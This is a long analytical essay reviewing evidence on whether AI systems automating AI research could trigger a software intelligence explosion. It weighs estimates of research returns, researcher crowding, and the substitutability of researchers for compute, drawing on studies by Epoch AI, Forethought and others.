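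This gain is partly specific to the skills that people test. For example, Millidge expects that Llama 2 still knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody measures that. Efficiency measured on such a skill might show no progress between the two models, or even a decline.

Much of the newer training data is synthetic, meaning AI systems generate it. Distillation is similar in that a small model learns from a larger one. The Epoch AI essay gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the earlier model BERT for 3% of BERT's training computation. This is a 33-fold gain in efficiency only if the computation used to train BERT is left out. The same problem arises when a large model generates training text for a small one.

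Ho, who wrote the essay, finds the case for data persuasive but is not sure data explains all of the gains. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

Millidge bases his view mainly on experience in the field, and proposed testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new data. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, report much the same experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model design and a public collection of text, then trained models with different combinations of design and text. Because the models had learned from different texts, their losses could not be compared fairly, so Patel and Han used ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

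With 10^19 operations, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text made training 12 times as efficient, and switching from the 2019 design to the 2025 design made it 3.7 times as efficient. That is 3.6 doublings from data and 1.9 from design, so data contributed almost twice as much. Changing both together raised efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the two separate results would give a 44-fold gain, which again overstates the total.

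The choice of tests strongly affects such results. One collection, the Pile, covers more subjects than the older OpenWebText but did much worse. Its patents, legal opinions and computer code probably help little with general questions in ordinary English. A programming test might have ranked the two collections differently.

Scale may also affect the gain from better data, but in the opposite direction, with the gain shrinking as models grow. Patel and Han suggest that small models need carefully chosen text because they can absorb so little, while large models can learn from a bigger, messier collection. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that with enough computation it is best not to filter at all. The 12-fold gain could therefore be much smaller at the scale of leading models. Including synthetic data, which the experiment left out, could make it larger.

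Efficiency comparisons also miss much of the value of research into model design. Patel and Han argue that its main achievement was making very large training runs possible. As models grow, training can become unstable or too slow, and chips can run out of memory. Inventions that prevent these failures may save no computation in a small experiment, but without them companies could not have used so many chips. If they are right, research effort contributed to the growth in computation as well as in efficiency.

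### Who does the work of improving data?

If much of the progress came from data, research effort may still have caused it, because people had to collect, filter and write the data, though many of them were not AI researchers. Millidge describes AI companies paying doctors, people with PhDs and other specialists to write difficult questions and worked answers. Companies also pay for training environments, such as copies of Amazon or Airbnb where AI systems can practise using a website. He estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, two suppliers of this kind of data, each have revenue of around $1 billion a year.

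Estimates of r that measure research effort only by AI companies' own staff and computation leave out the specialists. If spending on specialists grew faster than the other inputs, total effort grew faster than measured, and these estimates are too high. Millidge thinks this spending could plausibly be growing three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as spending on computation, but says he lacks the data to be confident.

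How much this work could contribute to a software intelligence explosion depends mainly on whether AI systems could do it themselves. Filtering existing text looks fairly easy to automate, because a system can train small models on different selections and see which does best. Patel and Han credit this point to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. However, most of the collections they tested were selections from the same scrape of the web, and there is a limit to how much developers can improve a fixed stock of text. Cunningham and colleagues also think filtering is probably a one-time gain. They are more optimistic about the data used in later stages of training, since AI systems could help design new environments.

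Millidge is more sceptical, arguing that if developers have to provide examples of every skill, today's systems still lack people's general ability to learn. Covering each skill separately would be slow and expensive, and he doubts that it would suddenly lead to systems far more capable than people. His argument is about data written by people, and it would be weaker if AI systems could produce good examples of skills they do not yet have. None of these experiments tested whether they can.

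Ho notes that progress from data may depend less on growing compute than progress from scale-dependent algorithms does. He therefore does not rule out a software intelligence explosion driven mainly by better training environments.

### How much can small experiments show?

The main weakness of the MIT study is that it extrapolates far beyond its experiments. The LSTM runs used less than about 10^17 operations, but the 3,360-fold total applies to a run about 100,000 times as large. Nobody has trained an LSTM that big, so the total compares real transformers with a hypothetical LSTM.

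The estimated total gain is therefore very sensitive to small errors in the curves. The team varied the difference between the slopes of the LSTM and transformer curves by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured performance at 10^16 operations unchanged. The total gain then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The switch to the transformer and the rebalancing of size against data accounted for most of the gain in every case, so the conclusion about scale is more reliable than the estimate of the total.

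The LSTM might also have done better with more careful tuning. The team found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, whereas researchers spent years learning to scale transformers. The loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9 when the team switched off one part of the standard LSTM recipe, a technique that prevents a model from memorising its training text. If a similar change helped large LSTMs more than small ones, the gap between the curves would narrow.

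Earlier studies disagree about whether a network's design changes how fast it improves with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites Droppo and Elibol (2021), who found that transformers improved faster than LSTMs at modeling speech. It also cites Bansal and colleagues (2022), who found that as training data grew, several designs, including a transformer-LSTM hybrid, improved at about the same rate.

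The study could also underestimate how much the gains depend on scale. It assigns mixture-of-experts models a constant twofold gain, but Forethought points to two later studies in which the gain rises with computation. Their estimates differ, with one estimating a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20.

### Did researchers find what they were looking for?

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large training runs, but suggest this was because companies expected to have more chips every year and looked for methods that would work well on more chips. If so, past progress would be a poor guide to a future with fixed computation. Had their computation been fixed, companies might have looked for better ways to use small training runs, as university researchers with few chips already do. AI systems trying to improve themselves on fixed hardware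 would have the same incentive.

This reply is only partly convincing. It explains why companies did not look for methods that help only small models, but not why they found so few that help at every scale, since a tenfold saving of that kind would have been worth billions of dollars to them. Ho suspects that such methods are hard to find, though he allows that a very large number of highly capable AI researchers might find them.

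Capability has recently risen without much growth in training computation, which is hard to explain if gains come mainly from applying old inventions at larger scale. Ho thinks better data is the more likely cause. But the gains may still have depended on earlier growth in computation. Much of the recent improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the successful attempts. Forethought notes that this works poorly on models that are too small, because they succeed too rarely to learn much. If so, companies had to reach a certain scale of computation before the method was useful, even if they did not need to keep growing afterwards.

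Forethought also argues that scale-dependence could make a software intelligence explosion more likely if it began later. Each increase in computation may make new kinds of algorithms worthwhile, and makes good ones easier to recognise. At today's scale, for example, even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM. AI researchers who started work with 10^32 operations available for a training run might find many improvements that nobody could have found with 10^27. The returns to research would then depend on how much computation was available when the hardware stopped growing, and past returns at smaller scales could overstate or understate later ones.

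## What are the measured returns to AI research?

Most published estimates of the returns to research, r, in AI and related software lie between 0.8 and 4. This range includes 1, the value above which progress would keep speeding up if AI systems did all the research on fixed hardware. All the AI estimates come from years when computation was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may also have depended on more chips.

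Each estimate compares a measure of efficiency with a measure of effort. Erdil and colleagues estimated returns for chess and four other kinds of software. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), whose results Chan and colleagues rely on, did the same for two of those kinds and added language models. Eth and Davidson collected the earlier estimates, added one for algorithms in general and adjusted the total by judgement.

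| Source | Field and period | Measure of efficiency | Measure of effort | r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess, 2013–2024 | Computation for a given playing strength | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Training computation | Authors of papers | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 (90%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Practice needed to learn a task | Authors of papers | 1.6 | Includes 1 |
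| Erdil and colleagues | Boolean satisfiability, 1997–2018 | Speed of programs | Authors of papers | 3.5 | Includes 1 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Speed of programs | Authors of papers | 1.1 | Includes 1 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Training computation | Published research | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | Practice needed to learn a task | Published research | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 (90%) |
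| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Training computation | Published research | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |
| From Ho and Whitfill's growth rates | OpenAI, 2022–2025 | Training computation | Staff and computation | 0.96 | – |
| Eth and Davidson | Algorithms in general, from 1970 | Steps needed for large problems | US programming jobs and degrees | 4 | – |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software, by judgement | Efficiency and capability | Cumulative research | 1–4, or 0.5–2 on fixed hardware | – |

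### Chess has the best data

Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers. Erdil and colleagues had more than 250 measurements of its strength over 11 years and a daily record of the number of tests run. They converted strength into computation using a known relationship, in which doubling computing time is worth about 99 rating points.

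Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so dividing the raw growth rates gives a high estimate of returns, 2.4. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the whole formula to the data, they got a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, so r was only 0.83. With that r, 23% annual growth in testing would eventually support efficiency growth of about 19% a year. The simple ratio overstates returns because Stockfish was temporarily improving much faster than that.

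The threshold of 1 is a little over one standard error above the estimate. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is roughly a one-in-eight chance that the true value is above 1. Epoch AI treats the result as weak evidence against a software intelligence explosion, and gives it more weight than the higher figures for other software because its data are much better.

Even so, a chess program is a poor substitute for AI research as a whole. Much of Stockfish's progress came in a single jump in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to judge positions. The effort measure also counts tests rather than people or ideas, so it is closer to experimental compute than to the number of researchers. And developers may run more tests when they expect a project to improve quickly, so part of the link between effort and progress may come from expected progress increasing effort. Erdil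 and colleagues could not find a way to correct for this, and they don't know whether it makes effort look more or less useful than it is.

### Estimates from a single growth rate

For the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of improvement for the whole period. In computer vision, for example, efficiency doubled every 9 months. They compared each field's rate with the number of people publishing papers on the subject.

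One average rate cannot determine λ, β and the initial pace of progress. Erdil and colleagues therefore used Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data. They chose a deliberately vague starting range and treated λ and β alike, so r had an even chance of being above 1 before they looked at any data. The median of 1.1 for linear programming is barely different from the starting median of 1.

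The medians for all four fields are above 1, but Epoch AI reports that none is significantly above 1. The four estimates also share a method, a starting assumption and a database of papers, so they are not independent confirmations.

The figure of 3.5 for Boolean satisfiability has especially weak support. Erdil and colleagues took the efficiency gain from a study whose abstract said that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. From this, they assumed that algorithms had doubled in efficiency every two years, the usual doubling time for hardware. If algorithms contributed more than hardware, the estimate of r is too low, but some satisfiability problems improved much more slowly than others.

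Eth and Davidson got their figure of 4 for algorithms in general by dividing 28% by 7%. The 28% is the median annual rate of improvement, for large problems, across the algorithm families that Sherry and Thompson studied. The 7% is their approximate summary of annual growth between 1970 and 2014, when American programming jobs rose about 12-fold and computer science degrees rose 20- to 25-fold. But most programmers don't invent algorithms, and the number who do could have grown much faster or slower than the profession. Eth and Davidson advise treating this result with great caution.

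### Working out r for an AI company

Ho and Whitfill also collected growth rates for OpenAI for the period after it released ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI's spending on computation grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They used a threefold annual gain in the training efficiency of language models as the growth rate of output.

To calculate r, we first convert these multiples into continuous growth rates by taking their natural logarithms. The results are 1.3 for computation, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for efficiency. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computation accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, so it gets two-thirds of the weight:

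growth of effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96

Changing the spending shares makes little difference to r. Ho and Whitfill put computation's share between 59% and 75%, which gives an r between 0.93 and 0.99. Leaving out computation raises r to 1.29 (1.1 divided by 0.85). Whether r is above or below 1 for this company therefore depends on whether the analyst counts computation as research effort.

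The estimate of r depends most on how fast efficiency rose. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a central estimate of 6-fold a year, which would make r 1.56. Ho guesses 10-fold when he includes post-training, which would make r 2. At 1.5-fold, the bottom of Epoch AI's widened interval for language models, r would be only 0.35. These figures are for a company whose staff and computation were both growing. If computation were fixed, only part of its research effort could grow, so r would overstate the feedback from AI researchers.

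### Why the ratio is easier to estimate than its parts

Suppose research effort has doubled every year for a long time and efficiency has risen by 1.2 doublings a year. A λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5 would fit this record exactly, but so would a λ of 1.2 and a β of 1, because λ/β is 1.2 in both cases. More years of the same growth would not help anyone choose between the two pairs.

According to Erdil and colleagues, separating λ from β requires periods when effort was high but efficiency was low, or the reverse. If the two always rise together, an analyst cannot separate how much progress slowed because ideas were harder to find from how much it sped up because more people were looking. In Bloom and colleagues' data on the American economy, the correlation between research effort and productivity is 0.974, so 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for estimating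 λ and β separately. This problem does not affect estimates of the ratio of λ to β.

For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues estimate λ at 0.29 to 6.02 and β at 0.22 to 4.05. The top of each range is about 20 times the bottom, compared with only three times for r.

The separate values matter when effort suddenly jumps, as it would if AI systems took over research. In the example above, ten times as much effort would at first make progress about 4 times as fast if λ is 0.6, but about 16 times as fast if λ is 1.2. We cannot use a history of smooth growth to predict which would happen.

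This weakens the most striking forecast in Chan and colleagues' paper, that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years of full automation. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the three fields, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and assumed that the first doubling of efficiency would take 4.5 months. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas crowding would make it less than twice as fast.

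If we keep their r of about 1.39 and their first doubling time but set λ to 1 (no crowding), the tenfold increase takes about 23 months instead of 17. With λ at 0.6, it takes about 37 months. Progress still accelerates in both cases, but the forecast of 1.5 years depends on values that the data hardly constrain. Any simulation that needs separate values for λ and β has the same problem. Errors in r also carry over to projections such as those in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*.

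### Which way do the faults push the estimates?

Counts of papers in one field miss ideas that come from other fields. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, shortcuts that carry information past a layer of a neural network. The transformer relies on them, but the idea came largely from computer vision, so a count of language research leaves out that computer vision work.

Leaving out relevant research effort can make r too high or too low, depending on how fast that effort grew. Suppose a new field grows from 100 researchers to 1,600, which is four doublings, while efficiency also doubles four times. Counting only this field gives an r of 1. But if researchers in an older field contributed equally to these gains, and their number grew from 1,000 to 2,000, then total effort rose from 1,100 to 3,600. That is about 1.7 doublings, which gives an r of 2.3. If the older field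 had grown faster than the new one, including it would have lowered r.

Counts of staff and computation at AI companies similarly leave out university research, although the companies use ideas from it. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at the companies. If so, the estimates overstate the growth of total effort and understate r. The error would be small if few academic ideas work at the scale of the leading models. The counts also leave out the outside specialists who write training data, which could make the estimates of r too high.

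A headcount also treats all researchers as equally productive. If a rapidly growing field recruited less able people over time, its useful effort grew more slowly than the number of authors, and the estimate of r is too low. If newer researchers had better tools or training, the estimate is too high.

For research output, the analysts have only an average rate of efficiency growth, which they assume was steady. Ho and Whitfill suggest that progress may have accelerated when companies began training models to reason at length. In that case, a long-run average would understate recent progress and the current r. But a burst of progress can also make the simple ratio far too high, as in the chess data. Without yearly measurements, nobody can tell how much of a recent increase reflects higher returns and how much is a temporary response to more effort.

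Chan and colleagues point out that growth in computation biases estimates of r upward more consistently, so r would be lower on fixed hardware than these records suggest. But most estimates leave out post-training and the software that helps models use tools, which biases them downward.

Using training efficiency in place of the number of AI researchers could bias the result in either direction, depending on whether companies use the efficiency gains to run more copies of a system or to build a better one. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, but call this assumption potentially questionable.

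Some of these biases raise estimates of r and others lower them, and their net effect is hard to predict because researchers have measured the size of hardly any of them. The published intervals mostly leave them out, so the real uncertainty is wider than the table suggests.

### Adjusting for capability and hardware

Eth and Davidson try to correct for some of these problems. They argue that r could be up to twice as high after including post-training and methods that make models run faster, and up to twice as high again after including capability gains that efficiency figures miss. Applying both adjustments in full would raise the computer vision estimate from 1.4 to 5.6. They settle on a range of about 1 to 4, then lower it to about 0.5 to 2 because hardware would be fixed in a software intelligence explosion.

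The adjustment for post-training is plausible but hard to estimate precisely. Ho's guess that efficiency rises 10-fold a year includes post-training, while his two papers on language models give central estimates of 2.7-fold and 6-fold a year for initial training. Dividing the logarithm of his guess by the logarithm of each estimate gives an upward adjustment by a factor of 1.3 to 2.3. This is close to what Eth and Davidson suggest, but Ho's guess has a very wide range.

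The adjustment adds the gains from post-training without adding the effort behind them. Companies hired people and bought computation to develop post-training, and this work probably grew quickly from a small base. If post-training doubled the growth rate of efficiency but including its researchers also raised the growth rate of effort by half, r would rise by only a third. The adjustment also applies a gain from language models to an estimate for computer vision, where the effort data come from a different group of researchers.

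The case for the capability adjustment depends on how much research a better model can do. In the board-game experiments described earlier, each doubling of training efficiency was worth about 1.18 doublings of run-time efficiency. At that rate, the adjustment would raise an r of 1.4 to 1.65, not to 2.8. If companies used every gain to make models smaller, training efficiency would rise twice as fast as the number of copies they could run, and r would fall to 0.7.

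AI research is very different from a simple board game, and a model that chooses better ideas to pursue might contribute far more than extra copies would. Eth and Davidson's factor of two is therefore possible, but they present it as a judgement, not a measurement. The adjustments for capability and post-training also overlap, because much of the gain from post-training consists of new capabilities. Multiplying them could count some progress twice.

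The downward adjustment for fixed hardware is even less certain. Eth and Davidson make it because researchers would no longer get more computation for experiments every year, and could no longer pick the easy ideas that become available at each new scale. They halve r but do not derive this figure from data.

Forethought's calculation for training runs of a fixed size, discussed in the previous section, halves r for the second reason alone. Ho and Whitfill consider the first reason and suggest dividing r by three, based on computation's share of research spending. If both reductions applied in full, r would fall to a sixth of its value, and even the top of Eth and Davidson's range would be about 0.67. But better algorithms could reduce the computation that experiments need, and researchers could concentrate on methods that need few experiments. The right reduction depends on how well researchers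 can replace computation, which *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* tries to estimate from records of four AI companies.

### What an estimate near 1 can settle

Ho and Whitfill's 90% interval for computer vision runs from 0.73 to 2.09. If AI systems did all the research, λ were 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency took a year, progress would slow down at the bottom of the interval, and a thousandfold gain would take about 22 years. At the top, progress would speed up, and the same gain would take about four and a half years.

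The central estimate of r is 1.26, but the interval includes 1, and values below 1 also fit the data reasonably well. The data therefore don't establish whether returns are high enough for acceleration (r above 1) or too low (r below 1).

The language model estimate is the strongest single result for acceleration, since its whole 90% interval lies above 1. But the lower end is only 1.07, and any correction that cut r by more than half would bring the central estimate of 1.89 below 1. With Ho and Whitfill's own discount for fixed computation, the interval becomes 0.36 to 1.07. The chess estimate is the strongest single result against acceleration, but it would reach 1 if it were only about 21% higher.

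When r is close to 1, its exact value also makes little practical difference for a long time. On the same assumptions as before, a thousandfold gain takes about 11 years if r is 0.95 and about 9 years if it is 1.05. It matters more whether r is well above or well below 1, and that cannot be determined from the estimates.

Researchers who accept similar estimates draw different conclusions from them. Epoch AI concludes that they do not provide strong evidence for a software intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson think one is at least decently likely if hardware is held constant and people do not prevent it. Chan and colleagues think the evidence suggests that diminishing returns would not prevent one, but they acknowledge that the data are limited. Epoch AI's conclusion seems the safest for fixed hardware, since every AI estimate comes from a period when hardware was growing. But the estimates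 are evidence against returns in software being as low as in the economy as a whole, where Erdil and colleagues put r at about 0.25.

Better records from AI companies would help. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, computation for experiments and computation for running AI researchers. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much progress they make. Random assignment would break the link between effort and computation that makes the historical record hard to interpret. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* agrees that the present data and models are flawed but doubts that experiments will settle the matter soon, because AI systems will probably be unable to do all of the research for the next year or two. Experiments in that period could show diminishing returns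 even if progress would keep accelerating once AI systems could do all of it.

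## Can more researchers make up for crowding and scarce compute?

In a software intelligence explosion, a company could have thousands of times as many researchers but no additional chips. The researchers' progress would depend on how much they got in each other's way and how well they could make do with scarce compute. The few estimates of how well researchers can replace compute contradict each other.

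### What causes crowding?

Adding researchers brings diminishing returns partly because they duplicate each other's work. Suppose a field has 100 promising ideas and each researcher picks one at random. A hundred researchers would try about 63 of the ideas, because many would pick the same ones. Two hundred would try about 87, or 1.37 times as many. In Jones's formula, that corresponds to a crowding exponent, λ, of about 0.45.

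A hundred AI researchers who immediately told each other what they were working on could avoid this duplication and try all 100 ideas. A second hundred would have nothing to do until the first results suggested new ideas, so coordination doesn't necessarily make a bigger team worthwhile. Copies of one AI system might duplicate even more work than people do, because they have the same knowledge and may think of the same ideas first unless somebody assigns them different ones.

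Companies would also have to share their results. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several research organisations and finds that sharing improvements can make progress self-amplifying for the group even when it isn't for any single member. But competing companies have good reason to keep their best methods secret, so each would probably repeat some of the others' work.

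Crowding also arises because some work has to happen in order. A project might take one researcher 100 days: 60 days of work that others could share, 20 days of thinking that has to be done in order, and 20 days of waiting for experiments. Ten researchers would need 46 days. If they also thought ten times as fast, they would need about 23 days, 20 of them spent waiting. Beyond that point, only smaller experiments or more chips would help much.

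The evidence on λ is thin. In the chess data, λ is 0.39, so doubling the number of tests sped up progress by only 31%. Ekerdt and Wu find that declining ability explains about half of the apparent crowding among human researchers, but this finding is hard to apply to the chess data, which count tests rather than people. The extra tests may still have been of weaker ideas. For other software, the data barely constrain λ.

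Nobody has measured λ for AI researchers. A thousandfold increase in their number would speed up progress 16-fold if λ is 0.4 and 250-fold if λ is 0.8, provided the researchers had enough compute.

### Combining researchers and compute

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other. Applied to AI research, it combines researchers, L, and experimental compute, K, into research effort, E:

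E = [α · K^ρ + (1 − α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

L and K both start at 1. The weight α (alpha) is the importance of compute at the start, and ρ (rho) determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is 2 and compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a cost-minimising company will use about 2% more compute per researcher.

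Take equal weights and a ρ of −0.4, which makes σ about 0.71. With compute fixed at 1, the formula becomes:

E = [0.5 + 0.5 · L^(−0.4)]^(−2.5)

As the number of researchers grows, L^(−0.4) shrinks towards zero and E approaches 0.5^(−2.5), so even an unlimited number of researchers could raise research effort only about 5.7-fold. The table compares this with the results for other values of σ, again with equal weights and fixed compute.

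| σ | Research effort with 10 times the researchers | With 1,000 times | With 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | None |

Crowding reduces the effect further. If λ is 0.6, the maximum 5.7-fold increase in research effort would speed up progress only 2.8-fold.

The rows differ little when the number of researchers rises only tenfold, and even less when it doubles. Doubling the number of researchers raises effort 1.38-fold if σ is 0.71 and 1.46-fold if σ is 2. Records in which the mix of inputs changes only slightly therefore provide little evidence about what millions of AI researchers could do.

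In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu show how the condition for sustained acceleration depends on σ. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, which is the usual condition. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight, 1 − α, must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so ideas must get easier to find as efficiency rises (a negative β). Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because a human team of constant size could then also produce an intelligence explosion.

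### How much does fixed compute reduce the returns?

Ho and Whitfill's threefold discount for fixed compute comes from the middle case, where σ is 1, with compute's two-thirds share of research spending as its weight:

E = K^(2/3) · L^(1/3)

With K fixed, a company needs eight times as many researchers to double its research effort. The return to labour alone is then a third of r, so r has to be above 3 for progress to accelerate. Dividing by three lowers the central estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63, the one for computer vision from 1.26 to 0.42, and the figure for OpenAI from 0.96 to 0.32.

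The factor of three stays constant as the number of researchers grows only if σ is 1. Otherwise, labour's weight changes. If it starts at one-third, a hundredfold increase in researchers would raise it to 83% if σ is 2 but lower it to 7% if σ is 0.71. So the discount could shrink or become much larger as AI researchers multiply.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue for the larger discount in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They cite Oberfield and Raval (2014), who estimate that σ between workers and equipment in American manufacturing is 0.7. Erdil and Barnett claim that at this value, a software intelligence explosion would die out before efficiency improved tenfold.

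Erdil and Barnett don't show the calculation, but the formula roughly supports them. Suppose the two weights start equal, experimental compute stays fixed, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. Progress speeds up only while r multiplied by labour's current weight is above 1. Labour's weight starts at one-half, so r must be above 2 for progress to accelerate at all. As the number of researchers grows, labour's weight falls, which eventually ends the acceleration. With σ at 0.71, this happens once efficiency has risen 5.7-fold if r is 3, or about tenfold if r is 3.5.

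Most published estimates of r are below 2, so on these assumptions progress would not start to accelerate, though its pace could still jump. If automation multiplied the number of researchers by 100 overnight, research effort would rise 3.9-fold. But labour's weight would have fallen to 14%, and the faster pace would gradually fade.

The argument is weak in its value of σ, which was estimated from factories. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) reports a later estimate by Oberfield and Raval of 0.5 to 0.7 for the United States, but notes that it describes traditional equipment, not AI. That range would put the ceiling between about 2 and 5. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that they know of no good estimate for AI research and can't rule out a σ of 1 or more. They still think a software intelligence explosion is unlikely, because inputs to production are often complements elsewhere in the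 economy.

They also point out that, of the fields they have studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each at about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but as they say, it doesn't show whether researchers could replace experiments.

### What do AI companies' own choices show?

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research directly, using data from OpenAI (2016–2024), DeepMind (2014–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). Over that decade, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of the two, and asked how much more compute per employee the companies used in response to the price change.

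If the price of compute halved relative to wages, a company with a σ of 0.5 would use 1.4 times as much compute per employee, and its spending on compute would fall relative to its spending on staff. With a σ of 2.58, it would use 6 times as much compute per employee, and the ratio of its compute spending to its staff spending would triple.

Whitfill and Wu's first version of the model counts raw computation and gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58. As compute got cheaper, the companies bought so much more of it per employee that compute and employees look like good substitutes, which would leave room for a software intelligence explosion.

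Their second version counts experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. These experiments became more expensive because models grew faster than computation got cheaper. The companies did not respond by relying more on researchers, which suggests that researchers cannot easily replace such experiments. The estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

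Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods:

| Sample or method | σ, counting raw compute | σ, counting large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

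The paper describes the results as similar throughout, but the estimates in the first column are less stable than that suggests. With the different compute prices, σ falls below 1, which makes researchers and compute mild complements instead of substitutes. With only the data from 2020 onwards, the standard error is about 0.65, too large to distinguish σ from 1. The estimates in the second column are always near or below zero. But after allowing for doubtful data, the main estimate there has a standard error of 0.42, so a value of 0.7, as in manufacturing, is only just within two standard errors.

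Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the versions. The first has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed enormously. Many of the figures for wages and chips are guesses, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. The companies' growing training runs also explain much of the variation, so it is hard to isolate the effect of prices.

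The largest gap in the data is experimental compute. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and year, so the number of large experiments in their second version is constant by assumption. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

Later work by Epoch AI suggests that most of the spending labelled as training did not go on the final training runs of released models. Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with $3 billion labelled training and about $2 billion labelled research. Denain and Wu (2026) report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that only about $500 million went on final runs of released models. The other 90%, about nine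 times as much, paid for experiments, synthetic data, models that OpenAI never released and other research.

A constant error of this kind would not affect σ, because Whitfill and Wu's method relies on changes over time within each company. But the ratio varies between companies. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 12% of research and development compute spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. They suggest that a company behind the leaders can copy what works and skip some experiments, which would fit MiniMax's share but not Z.ai's. If the ratio also changes as a company catches up or falls behind, assuming a constant third could distort the estimates.

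The 90% figure shows that AI companies find exploratory computation worth paying for, but not whether they could manage with less of it if they had many more researchers. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the estimates of σ inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu plan to use randomised trials to get better estimates.

### Do experiments have to be large?

The two versions of the model differ over whether better algorithms reduce the compute that useful experiments need. Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), a reply to Erdil and Barnett, argues that they do. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Both inputs double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ. The model then has no ceiling and doesn't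 need the threefold discount, and the condition for acceleration is again that r exceeds 1.

This works only if experiments can stay at the same level of capability. If a company uses better algorithms to train more capable models on the same chips, a test at 1% of the size of its largest run still takes 1% of that run's computation, so the company can't run more of these tests than before. Efficiency gains cancel out for this reason in Whitfill and Wu's second version.

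A company could avoid the compute shortage for a time by looking only for ways to match its existing AI researchers with less compute. It could test each method on models of that capability, which would take less and less compute to train. This would give it more copies of the same researcher, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds that lasting acceleration also requires capability to improve. The company would eventually need to know whether its methods worked on more capable models.

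Davidson replies that large experiments cannot have been a true bottleneck. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-full-size experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against a σ near zero, but not against a value like 0.71, because companies were hiring quickly over the same period. At σ = 0.71, ten times as many researchers would raise effort 2.4-fold even with the same number of experiments. The shortage of experiments would become severe only with much larger increases in staff.

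He also expects researchers to learn more from small runs. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, a company can run a thousand of them with the compute for one full-size experiment. Whitfill and Wu allow for this, but a single improvement only raises the limit on research effort. With σ at 0.71, a tenfold increase in the number of useful experiments raises that limit from 5.7 to 57 times the original level of effort. To keep raising it, researchers would have to learn from ever smaller fractions of a full training run.

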